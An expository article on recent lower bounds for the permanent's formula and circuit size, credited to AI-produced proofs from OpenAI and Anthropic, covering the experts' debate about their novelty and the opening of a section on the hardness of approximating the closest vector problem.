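When every entry of a matrix is 0 or 1, the permanent counts assignments. If the rows stand for workers, the columns stand for jobs, and a 1 means the worker can do the job, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

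The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most entries into zeros and find the determinant in about n³ steps. The same subtraction can change the permanent. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix of 1s has permanent 2, but subtracting the first row from the second leaves a row of zeros and a permanent of 0.

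### Circuits and formulas

Each operation in a circuit or formula is a gate with two inputs, each of which is a variable, a constant or an earlier result. A circuit can compute (x + y)⁸ with four gates by adding x and y and then squaring three times. Each squaring uses the previous result as both inputs.

A formula can't reuse results, so a drawing of it is a tree. The tree for ad + bc has an addition gate at the top and two multiplication gates below it, one with leaves a and d and the other with leaves b and c. A formula that computes (x + y)⁸ by the same squarings must contain x + y eight times, which takes 16 leaves. A formula with L leaves has L − 1 gates, so the number of leaves is a good measure of its size.

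### Valiant's two classes

In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined two classes of polynomials, now called VP and VNP, as algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Saptharishi, in *Recent Progress on Arithmetic Circuit Lower Bounds*, gives the definitions. VP contains the polynomials whose degree and circuit size both grow at most like a fixed power of the number of variables. The determinant is one of them. VNP contains the polynomials of the form

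f(x) = the sum of g(x, e) over all choices of e₁, …, eₘ from {0, 1},

where g is in VP and m also grows at most like a fixed power. Such a sum has 2ᵐ terms, so adding them one at a time takes exponentially many steps.

The permanent has this form. Each cell of the matrix gets a switch eᵢⱼ, and g is the product of two factors. The first factor is the product of 1 − ee′ over all pairs of switches e and e′ whose cells share a row or a column. It is 0 if two such cells are both switched on, and 1 otherwise. The second factor is the product of the sums eᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + eᵢₙxᵢₙ over all rows i. When no two switched-on cells share a row or column, this equals the product of the entries in those cells, or 0 if some row has no cell switched on. Summing g over all settings of the switches therefore gives the permanent.

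Valiant proved that the permanent is also complete for VNP, meaning that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of some matrix of polynomial size whose entries are variables and constants. The theorem excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) outlines the classic argument, which is that every polynomial in VNP is a sum of the above kind in which g has a small formula, and that the permanent can simulate formulas. Small circuits for the permanent would therefore give small circuits for everything in VNP. In a separate 1979 paper, Valiant proved that computing the permanent of a 0/1 matrix is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

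The conjecture that VP and VNP differ is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-size circuits compute the permanent. *Approaching the chasm at depth four* records a stronger conjecture, that circuits for the permanent must have exponential size. Raz (2010), in *Elusive Functions and Lower Bounds for Arithmetic Circuits*, counted super-polynomial lower bounds for explicit polynomials among the most challenging open problems in computational complexity. No such bounds are known even for general formulas, which are a weaker model than circuits. Any polynomial-size circuit in VP can be turned into a formula of size n^(c log n), for some constant c, by restructuring the circuit and then copying every result it reuses. Proving that formulas for the permanent must be larger than this for every c would therefore separate VP from VNP.

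Another version of the conjecture compares the permanent with the determinant directly. The 2 × 2 permanent, ad + bc, is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). For larger permanents, changing signs is not enough, and the determinant must be larger than the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the size of the determinant needed for the n × n permanent grows faster than any power of n. According to *The determinantal complexity of the 4×4 permanent is 15* (2026), the 4 × 4 permanent needs a 15 × 15 determinant. Grenet's general construction has size 2ⁿ − 1, which is 15 for n = 4, but the best general lower bound is only n²/2. A formula with s leaves can be turned into a determinant of size about s, so this lower bound also applies to formulas, though stronger bounds are known for them.

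### Ryser's formula

For the 2 × 2 matrix, Ryser's formula, the smallest known for the permanent, is

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

Expanding (a + b)(c + d) gives every product of one entry from each row, including ac and bd, which take both entries from the same column. The last two terms remove these. For an n × n matrix, Ryser's formula has one term for each non-empty set S of columns. To compute the term, add up the entries of each row that lie in S and multiply the n sums. The term has a plus sign if n − |S| is even and a minus sign if it is odd. When the terms are added, every product that misses a column cancels.

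The formula has n²2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves, counting each occurrence of a variable, which is 2^O(n). For n = 20 this is about 2 × 10⁸ leaves, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁹ for writing out all 20! products. The size still grows exponentially, and nobody has found a formula for the permanent that grows more slowly than that.

### The cubic record

The method behind the earlier lower bound comes from Kalorkoti's *A Lower Bound for the Formula Size of Rational Functions*, a 1982 conference paper with a 1985 journal version. Kalorkoti adapted an argument that Nechiporuk used in 1966 for formulas in logic. According to OpenAI, Kalorkoti's cubic bound for the determinant holds even for formulas that can divide, while the corresponding bound for the permanent, in a 2014 survey by Kayal and Saptharishi, is for formulas without division.

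Some papers write the record as n^(3/2), using n for the number of variables. If the matrix is n × n, the number of variables is N = n², so the record is N^(3/2) = n³, which agrees with the figure given here.

OpenAI's theorem raises the exponent from 3 to almost 4. For n ≥ 32, every formula for the permanent that uses addition, subtraction and multiplication has at least

n⁴/(128 log₂ n)

leaves labelled with variables. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a proof that Anthropic published and one of its own models found, gives the same order of growth. Both proofs keep Kalorkoti's method and apply it to much smaller groups of variables.

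### How a few variables force many leaves

Choose a group of variables, called a block, and expand the permanent in powers of those variables. For the 3 × 3 matrix and the block {a, e}, this gives

permanent = i·ae + fh·a + cg·e + (bdi + bfg + cdh).

The four coefficients are i, fh, cg and bdi + bfg + cdh. They contain only variables outside the block.

The method measures how many of the coefficients are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with constant coefficients connects them. For example, x + y, xy and x² + y² are not independent, because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, but any two of them are independent.

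A formula in which variables from the block label only t leaves can produce at most 4t − 2 independent coefficients. To see why, mark those t leaves and every gate above them. Suppose a marked gate has only one marked input, with value u. Its other input contains no block variables, so the gate can only add something to u, subtract, or multiply. The result has the form Au + B, where A and B contain no block variables. A whole chain of such gates still gives a single expression of this form, because

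A₂(A₁u + B₁) + B₂ = (A₂A₁)u + (A₂B₁ + B₂).

However long the chain is, it contributes only two quantities, A and B.

The remaining marked gates combine two marked inputs, and a tree with t marked leaves has exactly t − 1 such gates. Each receives two chains, which contribute at most four quantities, and the chain leading to the top of the formula adds two more. All the coefficients are polynomials in these quantities, of which there are at most 4(t − 1) + 2 = 4t − 2, so at most 4t − 2 coefficients can be algebraically independent.

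The formula (py + q)(rz + s) illustrates the lemma for the block {y, z}. Here t = 2, so the limit is 6. The coefficients are pr, ps, qr and qs, but only three are independent, because pr · qs = ps · qr.

This argument depends on the tree structure. In a circuit, gates can reuse values, so two marked values can meet repeatedly, and the number of marked inputs no longer limits the number of meetings. OpenAI's bound for circuits has a different proof.

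### Cutting the matrix into short blocks

If the blocks share no variables, each leaf belongs to at most one block, so the lower bounds for the blocks add up. The task is then to choose the blocks that give the largest total.

The matrix splits into n wrapped diagonals. In a 6 × 6 matrix, one runs through the cells (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 1). Using each diagonal as a block gives the cubic bound, because each of the n diagonals has about n² independent coefficients and therefore forces about n²/4 leaves.

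The new proofs cut each diagonal into pieces of only about 2 log₂ n cells. The number of blocks rises from n to about n²/(2 log₂ n). If every short piece still has about n² independent coefficients, the total is

n²/(2 log₂ n) × n²/4 = n⁴/(8 log₂ n),

up to the losses in the exact estimates. The table shows both choices for n = 1,000, using the block length in OpenAI's proof.

| Blocks | Cells in each | Number of blocks | Independent coefficients in each | Leaves forced in total |
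|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagonals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998,001 | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Short pieces | 20 | 50,000 | At least 960,400 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

A short piece contains 2% as many variables as a whole diagonal but forces nearly as many leaves. On average, each of the million variables must appear about 12,000 times in the formula, compared with about 250 times under the cubic bound. The general expression n⁴/(128 log₂ n) gives only 7.8 × 10⁸ leaves at n = 1,000, because OpenAI simplified it with cruder estimates that hold for all n ≥ 32.

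OpenAI credits a 2025 paper by Hrubeš and Joglekar as a close forerunner. They also packed the matrix with short blocks of about log n cells and added up the requirements, but they were studying how to write the permanent as a determinant in which each variable appears a limited number of times. The new part of the formula bound is the proof that each block has about n² independent coefficients.

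### Proving independence at a single point

A block of k cells along a diagonal has 2ᵏ coefficients, one for each subset T of its cells. Rearranging the rows and columns moves the block to the first k places on the main diagonal. The coefficient for T is the permanent of the matrix left after deleting the rows and columns of the cells in T and setting the other block cells to zero. With k = 20, there are 1,048,576 such permanents, each of a matrix almost as large as the original. The hard part is showing that nearly a million of them satisfy no polynomial relation.

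The Jacobian turns this into a linear algebra question. It is the matrix of partial derivatives, with a row for each coefficient and a column for each remaining variable. If a polynomial equation connected the coefficients, differentiating it would give a linear relation among the rows at all values of the variables. So it is enough to find one set of values at which the rows are linearly independent. For x + y and xy, the rows are (1, 1) and (y, x). At x = 1 and y = 0 they become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are linearly independent, so no polynomial equation connects x + y and xy.

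For the permanent, the values must keep thousands of derivatives simple enough to calculate. Anthropic's proof divides the matrix into four parts. Let m = n − k be the number of rows, and also of columns, outside the block.

- The k × k part that contains the block is zero.
- The m × m part outside the block's rows and columns consists of 1s.
- The two remaining parts, which link the block to the outside, contain powers of a complex number ω.

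M is the largest number of the form 2ᵃ − 1 that does not exceed m, and ω is a primitive M-th root of unity, which means that ω^M = 1 and no smaller positive power of ω equals 1. In the row of block cell i, the entry in outside column w is ω^(g(i)w), where g(i) is a whole-number weight. The entries in the block's columns follow the same pattern, with weights h(i). Both links are zero beyond the first M outside positions.

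Now take the coefficient for T and differentiate it with respect to the variable in outside row u and column v, where u and v are at most M. This removes row u and column v. Let K be the set of block cells that are not in T, and let κ be their number. Because the k × k part is zero, each row in K has to take its entry from an outside column, and each column in K from an outside row. The outside rows and columns that are still unused can then pair up in any of (m − 1 − κ)! ways, and each pairing contributes a factor of 1. The derivative is therefore

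(m − 1 − κ)! × (a sum that depends on v) × (a sum that depends on u).

Roots of unity make both sums easy to evaluate. With one row in K, of weight g, the first sum adds up ω^(gw) over all w from 1 to M except v. The full set of M powers adds up to zero, provided that g is not a multiple of M, so leaving out one term gives −ω^(gv). With two rows of weights g₁ and g₂, which must choose different columns, the same calculation gives 2ω^((g₁+g₂)v). In general the sum is

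(−1)^κ κ! ω^(Gv),

where G is the sum of the weights g(i) over K. This holds as long as no group of weights in K adds up to a multiple of M. The second sum gives (−1)^κ κ! ω^(Hu), where H is the sum of the weights h(i).

Each row of the Jacobian is now a nonzero constant times ω^(Gv+Hu), a wave on an M × M grid with frequencies G and H. Waves with different frequency pairs are linearly independent, which is the fact behind the discrete Fourier transform. The problem is now to choose the weights so that many sets K have different pairs (G, H).

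Anthropic's proof selects two groups of a − 1 cells from the block. The members of K in one group spell out a binary number x, and those in the other spell out a binary number y. Powers of two serve as weights, chosen so that

G = x + y and H = x + 2y.

Subtracting gives y = H − G, and then x = G − y, so different sets have different frequencies. The simpler choice G = x and H = y would give some cells the weight 0, which is a multiple of M and would break the formula for the sums.

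The remaining obstacle is that, for a non-empty set, x + 2y can equal M, although x + y always lies between 1 and M − 1. The proof discards every K that contains a subset with x + 2y = M. There are 2^(a−2) such subsets, each with at least a cells, and each lies inside at most 2^(a−2) of the 4^(a−1) possible sets K. The proof therefore discards at most a quarter of the sets K, and the rest give at least 3n²/256 independent coefficients for each block.

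### Where OpenAI's proof agrees and differs

The two proofs have the same structure. Both use the count of 4t − 2, the wrapped diagonals, pieces of about 2 log₂ n cells, a zero part and a part filled with 1s, and a Jacobian whose entries separate into a row factor and a column factor. They differ in the numbers that link the block to the outside.

OpenAI assigns a different number p_v to each outside column and a different number q_u to each outside row. In half of the block's rows, the entries are p_v, p_v², p_v⁴ and so on, with the exponent doubling from row to row. The other half of the block's columns contain the same powers of q_u. All other linking entries are 1.

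OpenAI's smallest example is a 5 × 5 matrix with a block of two cells and three outside rows and columns. The permanent has four coefficients in the block variables. Their derivatives with respect to the outside variable in row u and column v are

2, 2G_v, 2H_u and G_vH_u,

where G_v is the sum of the two p's other than p_v, and H_u is the sum of the two q's other than q_u. One derivative is constant, one changes only with the column, one changes only with the row, and the last is a product. For two rows and two columns, these give four independent rows of the Jacobian, because the p's are all different and so are the q's.

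For larger blocks, the entry is a nonzero constant times A(p_v)B(q_u), where A and B are polynomials of degrees exactly x and y. As before, x and y are binary numbers between 0 and m − 1 that describe the choice of cells. Polynomials of degrees 0, 1, …, m − 1 are linearly independent at any m different points because the Vandermonde determinant is not zero. Hence all m² combinations of x and y give independent coefficients, and no sets have to be discarded.

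| | OpenAI's proof | Anthropic's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in each block, k | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ | ⌈2 log₂ n⌉ + 4 |
| Linking entries | Powers of distinct numbers | Powers of a root of unity |
| Independent coefficients in each block | At least (n − k)² | At least 3n²/256 |
| Range of n | From 32 | From 4,096 |
| Formulas with division | Included | Not treated |

At n = 4,096, adding up the blocks gives about 2.9 × 10¹² leaves in OpenAI's proof and about 1.2 × 10¹¹ in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's bound is about 25 times larger, though both bounds have the same order of growth.

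OpenAI's proof also covers formulas that can divide, for which its bound is n⁴/(192 log₂ n). In these formulas, a chain with one marked input turns u into (au + b)/(cu + d) instead of Au + B. Multiplying a, b, c and d by the same factor leaves the fraction unchanged, so three quantities describe the chain, and the limit of 4t − 2 becomes 6t − 3. The independence argument stays the same. The values chosen for the Jacobian might make some denominator in the formula zero, but the proof substitutes them only into the permanent's coefficients.

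### Why the determinant escapes

The same choice of values fails for the determinant. The part filled with 1s contributes (m − 1 − κ)! to the permanent because every pairing counts as +1. In the determinant, the signs cancel when this part has two or more rows, so the derivatives are all zero.

Other values would not help, because the determinant's coefficients satisfy many relations. Elimination, which preserves the determinant, can remove the entries that link the block to the outside part, W. The determinant then equals det W times the determinant of a k × k matrix, which is the sum of a diagonal matrix of the block variables and a matrix S that contains none of them. All 2ᵏ coefficients can therefore be calculated from det W and the k² entries of S, so at most k² + 1 of them are independent. For k = 20, the determinant has at most 401 independent coefficients, while the permanent has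 at least 960,400 when n = 1,000.

OpenAI proved that no other choice of blocks lets this method improve on the order of growth of Kalorkoti's bound for the determinant. Any k cells of the matrix have at most nk independent coefficients. Blocks without common variables contain at most n² cells in total, so their independent coefficients add up to at most n³.

This doesn't show that the determinant has formulas smaller than n⁴/log n. The smallest known ones have size n^O(log n), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof includes a remark that formulas of that size rule out a lower bound for the determinant as strong as the one for the permanent. The remark is mistaken, since a lower bound of order n⁴/log n would be compatible with formulas that large. The theorem on the permanent does not depend on the remark.

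### The ceiling of the method

For the permanent, a counting argument shows a limit on the method. No variable appears more than once in any product, so a block of k cells has at most 2ᵏ coefficients. These coefficients are polynomials in the other n² − k variables, so at most n² − k of them can be independent. The block therefore has at most as many independent coefficients as the smaller of 2ᵏ and n².

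What matters for the total is this number divided by k, because longer blocks leave room for fewer of them. While k is below 2 log₂ n, the limit is 2ᵏ, and 2ᵏ/k grows with k. Beyond that point the limit is n², and n²/k shrinks. The best value is therefore about n²/(2 log₂ n) independent coefficients per cell. Multiplying by the n² cells gives at most about

n⁴/(2 log₂ n)

independent coefficients over all blocks, and the count of 4t − 2 turns this into about n⁴/(8 log₂ n) leaves. The new theorem already has this order of growth. At n = 1,000 the best block length is 20, the one OpenAI uses, and its 1.2 × 10¹⁰ leaves are about 96% of the most that the method could give.

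A lower bound of order n⁴ would therefore need a different argument. Chatterjee, Kumar, She and Volk gave one for another polynomial in 2022, proving a lower bound of order N² on the size of formulas for an elementary symmetric polynomial in N variables. This polynomial is the sum of all products of a fixed number of different variables. The permanent has N = n² variables, so the new bound is of order N²/log N. It is the largest known lower bound for the permanent, but not for formulas in general.

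## The permanent: how many gates a circuit needs, and whether the result is new

Until August 2026, the only lower bound known for general circuits computing the permanent was a trivial one. The n × n permanent depends on n² variables and each gate has two inputs, so combining all the variables into one output takes at least n² − 1 gates. The other main theorem in Chapter 5 of OpenAI's manuscript concerns circuits that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. For n ≥ 2¹⁶, every such circuit for the permanent has at least

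(n²/144)(log₂ log₂ n − 3)

gates, which is of order n² log log n.

The extra factor grows without limit, but very slowly: log₂ log₂ n is only 8 at n = 2²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁷⁷. Because of the constants 144 and 3, the new bound exceeds n² only when log₂ log₂ n is above 147, which requires an n with more than 10⁴⁴ binary digits. The theorem is therefore about the rate of growth, and n² − 1 is still the better bound for any matrix that could be written down.

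### Strassen's degree bound

The proof combines two classical results, one by Volker Strassen from 1973 and one by Walter Baur and Strassen from 1983. The power sum x₁ⁿ + … + xₙⁿ shows how they work.

Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is nxᵢⁿ⁻¹. Setting all n derivatives equal to n gives the equations xᵢⁿ⁻¹ = 1. Each has n − 1 complex solutions, so the system has (n − 1)ⁿ.

A circuit that computes these derivatives gives another description of the same solutions. Introduce a new variable v for the output of each multiplication gate. The gate's two inputs, A and B, are sums of earlier variables with constant coefficients, so the gate contributes an equation v = AB of degree 2. Additions need no equations of their own, and the conditions on the outputs have degree 1. By Bézout's theorem, a system with finitely many solutions has at most as many as the product of the degrees of its equations.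 Two ellipses, for example, meet in at most 2 × 2 = 4 points. A circuit with q multiplications therefore allows at most 2^q solutions, and

(n − 1)ⁿ ≤ 2^q, or q ≥ n log₂(n − 1).

### Derivatives at three times the cost

This inequality gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed to compute all n derivatives together. Baur and Strassen proved that computing a polynomial and all its first derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications as computing the polynomial alone, however many variables it has. Dividing the bound by three therefore gives a lower bound for the polynomial itself.

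The method works backwards through the circuit. At a gate v = ab, it uses the chain rule, multiplying the derivative with respect to v by b to get a contribution to the derivative with respect to a, and by a to get a contribution to the derivative with respect to b. Each original multiplication adds at most two more. For instance, a circuit for xyz can compute u = xy and then uz. The derivative with respect to z is u, which the circuit has already computed, and the derivative with respect to u is z. Multiplying z by y and by x gives the derivatives with respect to x and y, so all three derivatives need only two extra multiplications.

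If a circuit computes the power sum with L multiplications, then 3L ≥ n log₂(n − 1). For n = 1,025, the right-hand side is 10,250, so L is at least 3,417. Computing each power separately takes ten squarings and one more multiplication per power, or 11,275 multiplications in total. The lower bound is within a constant factor of this method's count, so the minimum number of multiplications is of order n log n.

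### What the permanent required

Counting solutions also works for polynomials more complicated than single powers. If k polynomials in k variables have only terms of degree e, and their only common zero is the origin, then they take a typical list of k values at exactly eᵏ points.

The permanent's derivatives do not meet this condition. The derivative with respect to an entry is the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column. If a matrix has two zero rows, deleting one row and one column always leaves a zero row, so all the derivatives are zero. The matrices with two given rows equal to zero form a space of dimension n² − 2n, so a subspace that meets it only at the origin has dimension at most 2n. The method, applied directly, therefore gives a bound of order n log n at best, which is worse than the trivial bound.

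OpenAI's proof first replaces some matrix entries with constants. This turns a circuit for the permanent into a circuit for a simpler polynomial P without adding any multiplications, so a lower bound for P also holds for the permanent. The hard part is choosing constants so that P still has about n² variables and a growing degree but few critical points, meaning points where all its first derivatives are zero.

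The building block for P is a table of variables with t rows and s columns. Its polynomial is the sum of the permanents of all d × d submatrices. When d = 2, to get the derivative with respect to a variable, take each of the other rows, subtract its entry in that variable's column from its row sum, and add the results. If all these derivatives are zero, every entry must equal its row sum. The t row sums then determine the whole table, so the critical points form a set of dimension at most t, although the table has ts variables.

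For larger d, OpenAI showed that 2ᵗ − 1 numbers shared by the whole table, together with d − 2 numbers for each column, leave only finitely many critical points. The dimension is therefore at most

2ᵗ − 1 + s(d − 2).

The proof sets t = 4d, makes s about n/2 and stacks enough tables to fill about half the rows of the matrix. At n = 2¹⁶, d is 4 and each table has 16 rows, 32,772 columns and 524,352 variables. The set of critical points for each table has dimension at most 65,535 + 65,544 = 131,079, just under a quarter of the number of variables. This is small enough for a subspace of order n² dimensions to avoid all critical points except the origin, and counting solutions then gives a bound of order n² log d. Because 2ᵗ must not exceed n by much, t and therefore d can only be about log n, which makes log d about log log n.

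P must also come from a single permanent, because computing each table's polynomial separately could cost extra gates. OpenAI's smallest example is the matrix with rows (a, b, 1, 1), (c, e, 1, 1), (f, g, 2, −2) and (h, i, 2, −2). Its permanent is

−8(ae + bc) + 2(fi + gh),

a weighted sum of two separate 2 × 2 permanents. A product of one variable from the upper two rows and one from the lower two has the coefficient 1 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = 0, so all the mixed terms cancel. For larger d, the construction uses d-th roots of unity in place of 1 and −1.

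The determinant of the same matrix does not split in this way. OpenAI proved that, for n ≥ 5, this method cannot give a bound above (n − 1)log₂(n − 1)/3 for the determinant, whatever constants are chosen.

### Improvements since August

*An n² log log n Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (Guo, 2026) extends the theorem to circuits that can divide. For large n, these circuits need at least about (n²/12) log₂ log₂ n multiplications and divisions. The extension relies on the original theorems of Strassen and of Baur and Strassen, which already allowed division. Guo presented this step as a new technique in the first version of the paper, but credited it to Baur and Strassen in the second.

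Guo also proved a bound of order n² log n using another OpenAI manuscript, dated 24 September. The method can improve this bound only by a constant factor, because the permanent has n² variables and its derivatives have degree n − 1, so the count cannot exceed (n − 1) to the power n². At practical sizes, an elementary bound of n²/2 multiplications and divisions is better. Guo's explicit bound, (n²/119,790) log₂(n/44), exceeds it only once n reaches about 2⁵⁹⁹⁰⁰.

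### The exchange on Aaronson's blog

After Aaronson said the circuit bound was the result that excited him most, two commenters on his blog disagreed. One, signing as Robert, wrote that Baur and Strassen's method had long given bounds of order N log N for other explicit polynomials in N variables. OpenAI's bound is only of order N log log N, where N = n². Robert expected that an expert asked for such a bound would have tried this method first and probably reached a similar result. Robert also regretted that an AI company had used up a good training project for a student.

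The other commenter, Tuque Offsets, thought the chapter was among the weakest parts of the manuscript. Offsets called applying the classical techniques to the permanent "non-trivial work" that would have been science fiction for an AI a year earlier, but considered it far from a breakthrough.

The numerical comparison is correct. Saptharishi's survey also gives N log N as the best known lower bound on general circuits for any explicit polynomial in N variables, and a bound of that order is known for the power sum. The permanent of an n × n matrix has n² variables, so Guo's later bound of order n² log n only matches that record.

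Tuque Offsets also complained that the manuscript "reluctantly admits" the stronger bounds after about 11 sections and explains the classical techniques at length without proper credit. In the 1 August version, the stronger bounds do appear only in Section 12, the chapter's last. The complaint about credit is partly justified. The overview in Section 2 cites Baur and Strassen for the derivatives, and Section 4 names their theorem, but both sections explain how to count solutions without citing Strassen's 1973 paper, even though Section 2 uses the power sum as its example. Section 12 credits Strassen and describes the proof as a combination of two classical ideas. For formulas, Section 8 calls the method standard and cites a survey. A reader of the overview alone could therefore mistake Strassen's argument for a new one, but the chapter as a whole does not present it as new. OpenAI updated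 the chapter on 6 August, and Guo's citations show that the main theorem and the steps of its proof stayed the same.

### What the bound contributes to VP versus VNP

Tuque Offsets doubted that the proof could lead towards separating VP from VNP, because the proof's method cannot distinguish the permanent from polynomials that are easy to compute, such as the elementary symmetric polynomials. For example, the power sum has circuits with on the order of n log n gates, yet the method gives it a lower bound as strong, relative to its number of variables, as the best it can give for the permanent. Having many solutions is therefore not evidence that a polynomial is hard. The best bound the method can give for the permanent, of order n² log n, is also far below the super-polynomial bound that a separation requires.

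The argument's failure for the determinant is still relevant, because the determinant has polynomial-size circuits and any proof that the permanent has none must use a property that the determinant lacks. OpenAI's proof uses such a property, but this is not enough for a separation. The theorem does not even show that the permanent is harder than the determinant, whose smallest known circuits are also larger than order n² log log n.

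### Whether anyone had tried

Aaronson asked why the bound for the permanent had stayed at n² for decades if the theorem was only an application of Baur and Strassen's method. He noted that the problem was famous and central to Ketan Mulmuley's geometric complexity theory programme. Robert replied that the programme concerns a different measure, determinantal complexity, which is the smallest m for which a polynomial is the determinant of an m × m matrix whose entries have degree at most 1. He had never heard anyone ask for a circuit bound above order n² for the permanent, but he could not know how many people had tried privately. Aaronson answered that the question seemed so fundamental that, if known techniques could easily have settled it, people were at fault for not having done so.

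Circuit size and determinantal complexity are related, but a bound on one does not simply carry over to the other. Ruling out polynomial-size circuits for the permanent through determinantal complexity would require showing that it grows faster than n^(c log n) for every constant c. For the power sum, the number of gates needed was known to be of order n log n, while the best lower bound on determinantal complexity was only about 1.5n.

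The literature supports Robert's account of where researchers had put their effort. After giving the n log n record, Saptharishi's survey turns to restricted models, especially circuits of small depth. For general circuits, the natural target was to beat n log n for some explicit polynomial, and a bound of order N log log N for the permanent would not have done that. For circuits in which xy and yx count as different, the record had also stood at n log n for decades. Shastri (2026) raised it to n² in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Noncommutative Circuits*, using new proof ingredients from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

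OpenAI's announcement at first described all ten problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". A later wording, which the website Human Progress quotes, was that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The original wording is true of the circuit bound in that nobody had published anything better than order n². But it suggests that people had tried and failed, and neither Aaronson nor Robert named an attempt.

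Experts may still not have found the proof easily. In September, *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (Kumar and Volk, 2026) proved a bound of order n² for the power sum. The previous record, also by Kumar and Volk, was about 1.5n. The proof adapts Strassen's count of solutions. Suppose that the power sum is the determinant of an m × m matrix M whose entries have degree at most 1. At a point where M has rank m − 1, there are nonzero vectors u and v with uᵀM = 0 and Mv = 0. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is then uᵀMᵢv times a constant that is the same for every i, where Mᵢ contains the coefficients of xᵢ in M. The derivatives can therefore be described by quadratic equations in the 2m coordinates of u and v, and Bézout's theorem again limits the number of solutions. The ordinary theorem gives a bound of order n log n, and a version for equations that are linear in each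 group of variables gives order n².

Kumar and Volk had worked on this question, and Strassen's argument was more than fifty years old. They found the outline of their proof while using Astra to study an AI-assisted paper by Karthik Sheshadri, which claimed the same result with an argument they could not follow. Their case shows that specialists can overlook a use of a classical technique even on a problem they are studying.

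The best lower bound on the permanent's determinantal complexity had been n²/2 since 2004. OpenAI's manuscript of 24 September raised it to order n³.

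## The closest vector problem: how hard it is to approximate

The lower bounds for the permanent apply directly to the number of operations needed to compute it. For most computational problems, nobody can prove useful bounds of that kind, so researchers rely on reductions instead. Chapter 7 of OpenAI's manuscript uses a reduction to show that even a fairly rough answer to the closest vector problem (CVP) is NP-hard to find.

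A basis of a lattice is a set of n independent vectors whose whole-number combinations make up the lattice. The same lattice has many bases. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate all points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, and so do (1, 0) and (5, 1), because (5, 1) − 5(1, 0) = (0, 1). The input to CVP is a basis and a target point, and the task is to find the lattice point nearest to the target.

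An obvious method is to write the target as a combination of the basis vectors and round each coefficient to the nearest whole number. Let the target be (0.4, 0.4). In the first basis both coefficients round to 0, which gives the correct answer, (0, 0), at a distance of 0.57. In the second basis,

(0.4, 0.4) = −1.6 (1, 0) + 0.4 (5, 1).

The coefficients round to −2 and 0, so the method returns (−2, 0), at a distance of 2.43. It fails because the two basis vectors point in nearly the same direction. A better basis is easy to find in the plane, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a good enough one in high dimensions.

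An algorithm approximates CVP within a factor γ if the lattice point it returns is never more than γ times as far from the target as the nearest lattice point. The point (−2, 0) is 4.3 times as far from the target as (0, 0), so it is acceptable for γ = 5 but not for γ = 4. A larger γ makes the problem easier, and the question is how fast γ can grow with the dimension n while the problem remains NP-hard.

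### What was known before August 2026

Peter van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that finding the exact answer is NP-hard. In 1997 Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk extended this to every constant factor. Dinur, Kindler and Safra reached growing factors in 1998, and the 2003 version of their work, written with Raz, proves NP-hardness within

n^(a/log log n)

for some constant a > 0. This grows faster than every fixed power of log n. But the exponent a/log log n tends to zero, so the factor eventually falls below n^c for every fixed c > 0.

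The known algorithms achieve only much larger factors. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds a basis of fairly short vectors in polynomial time. In 1986, Babai used such bases to approximate CVP within a factor of about 2^(n/2). Later polynomial-time algorithms reduced the exponent only to order n log log n/log n, so their factors are still nearly exponential.

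Approximating the closest vector problem probably stops being NP-hard at a factor of about √n, where n is the dimension of the lattice. Goldreich and Goldwasser gave evidence for this with a conversation between a sceptic and a prover who has unlimited computing power. For an approximation factor γ and a distance r, the prover wants to show that every lattice point is more than γr from the target. The sceptic secretly picks either a lattice point or a copy of the target shifted by a lattice vector, shows the prover a random point within γr/2 of it, and asks which kind it picked. If the prover's claim is true, the balls of radius γr/2 around lattice points do not overlap those around copies of the target, so the prover can always answer correctly. If the target is instead within r of the lattice and γ is at least about √(n/log n), the balls overlap so much that the prover sometimes has to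 guess, and enough repetitions expose the false claim.

Aharonov and Regev later replaced the interactive proof with a written one that can be checked in polynomial time, for factors of at least C√n, where C is a constant. If CVP were NP-hard at such a factor, every unsatisfiable 3SAT formula would have a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

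The exponent in the 2003 theorem shrinks to zero as n grows, while the apparent limit is an exponent of 1/2. No unconditional result was known in between, so the natural next step was to prove hardness of approximation within a fixed power of n. Moshkovitz and Mukhopadhyay had done this, but only by assuming the Projection Games Conjecture, an unproved stronger form of the theorem used in the earlier proofs.

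### From equations to a lattice

OpenAI's theorem shows, without such an assumption, that approximating the closest vector problem within a factor of n^(1/400) is NP-hard. The proof uses a deterministic reduction that turns a 3SAT formula into a lattice and a target point. If the formula is satisfiable, some lattice point is within a distance r of the target. Otherwise, every lattice point is more than n^(1/400) times r away.

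The reduction first turns the formula into a system of linear equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the system has a solution with few 1s; otherwise, every solution has many. This step is new, and a standard construction then turns the number of 1s into a distance.

For example, every solution of the equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₃ + x₄ = 1 has exactly two 1s. The corresponding lattice consists of all integer vectors z for which z₁ + z₂ and z₃ + z₄ are even. The target can be any solution, such as (1, 0, 1, 0). The lattice point (0, 0, 0, 0) is at distance √2 from it, and no lattice point is closer.

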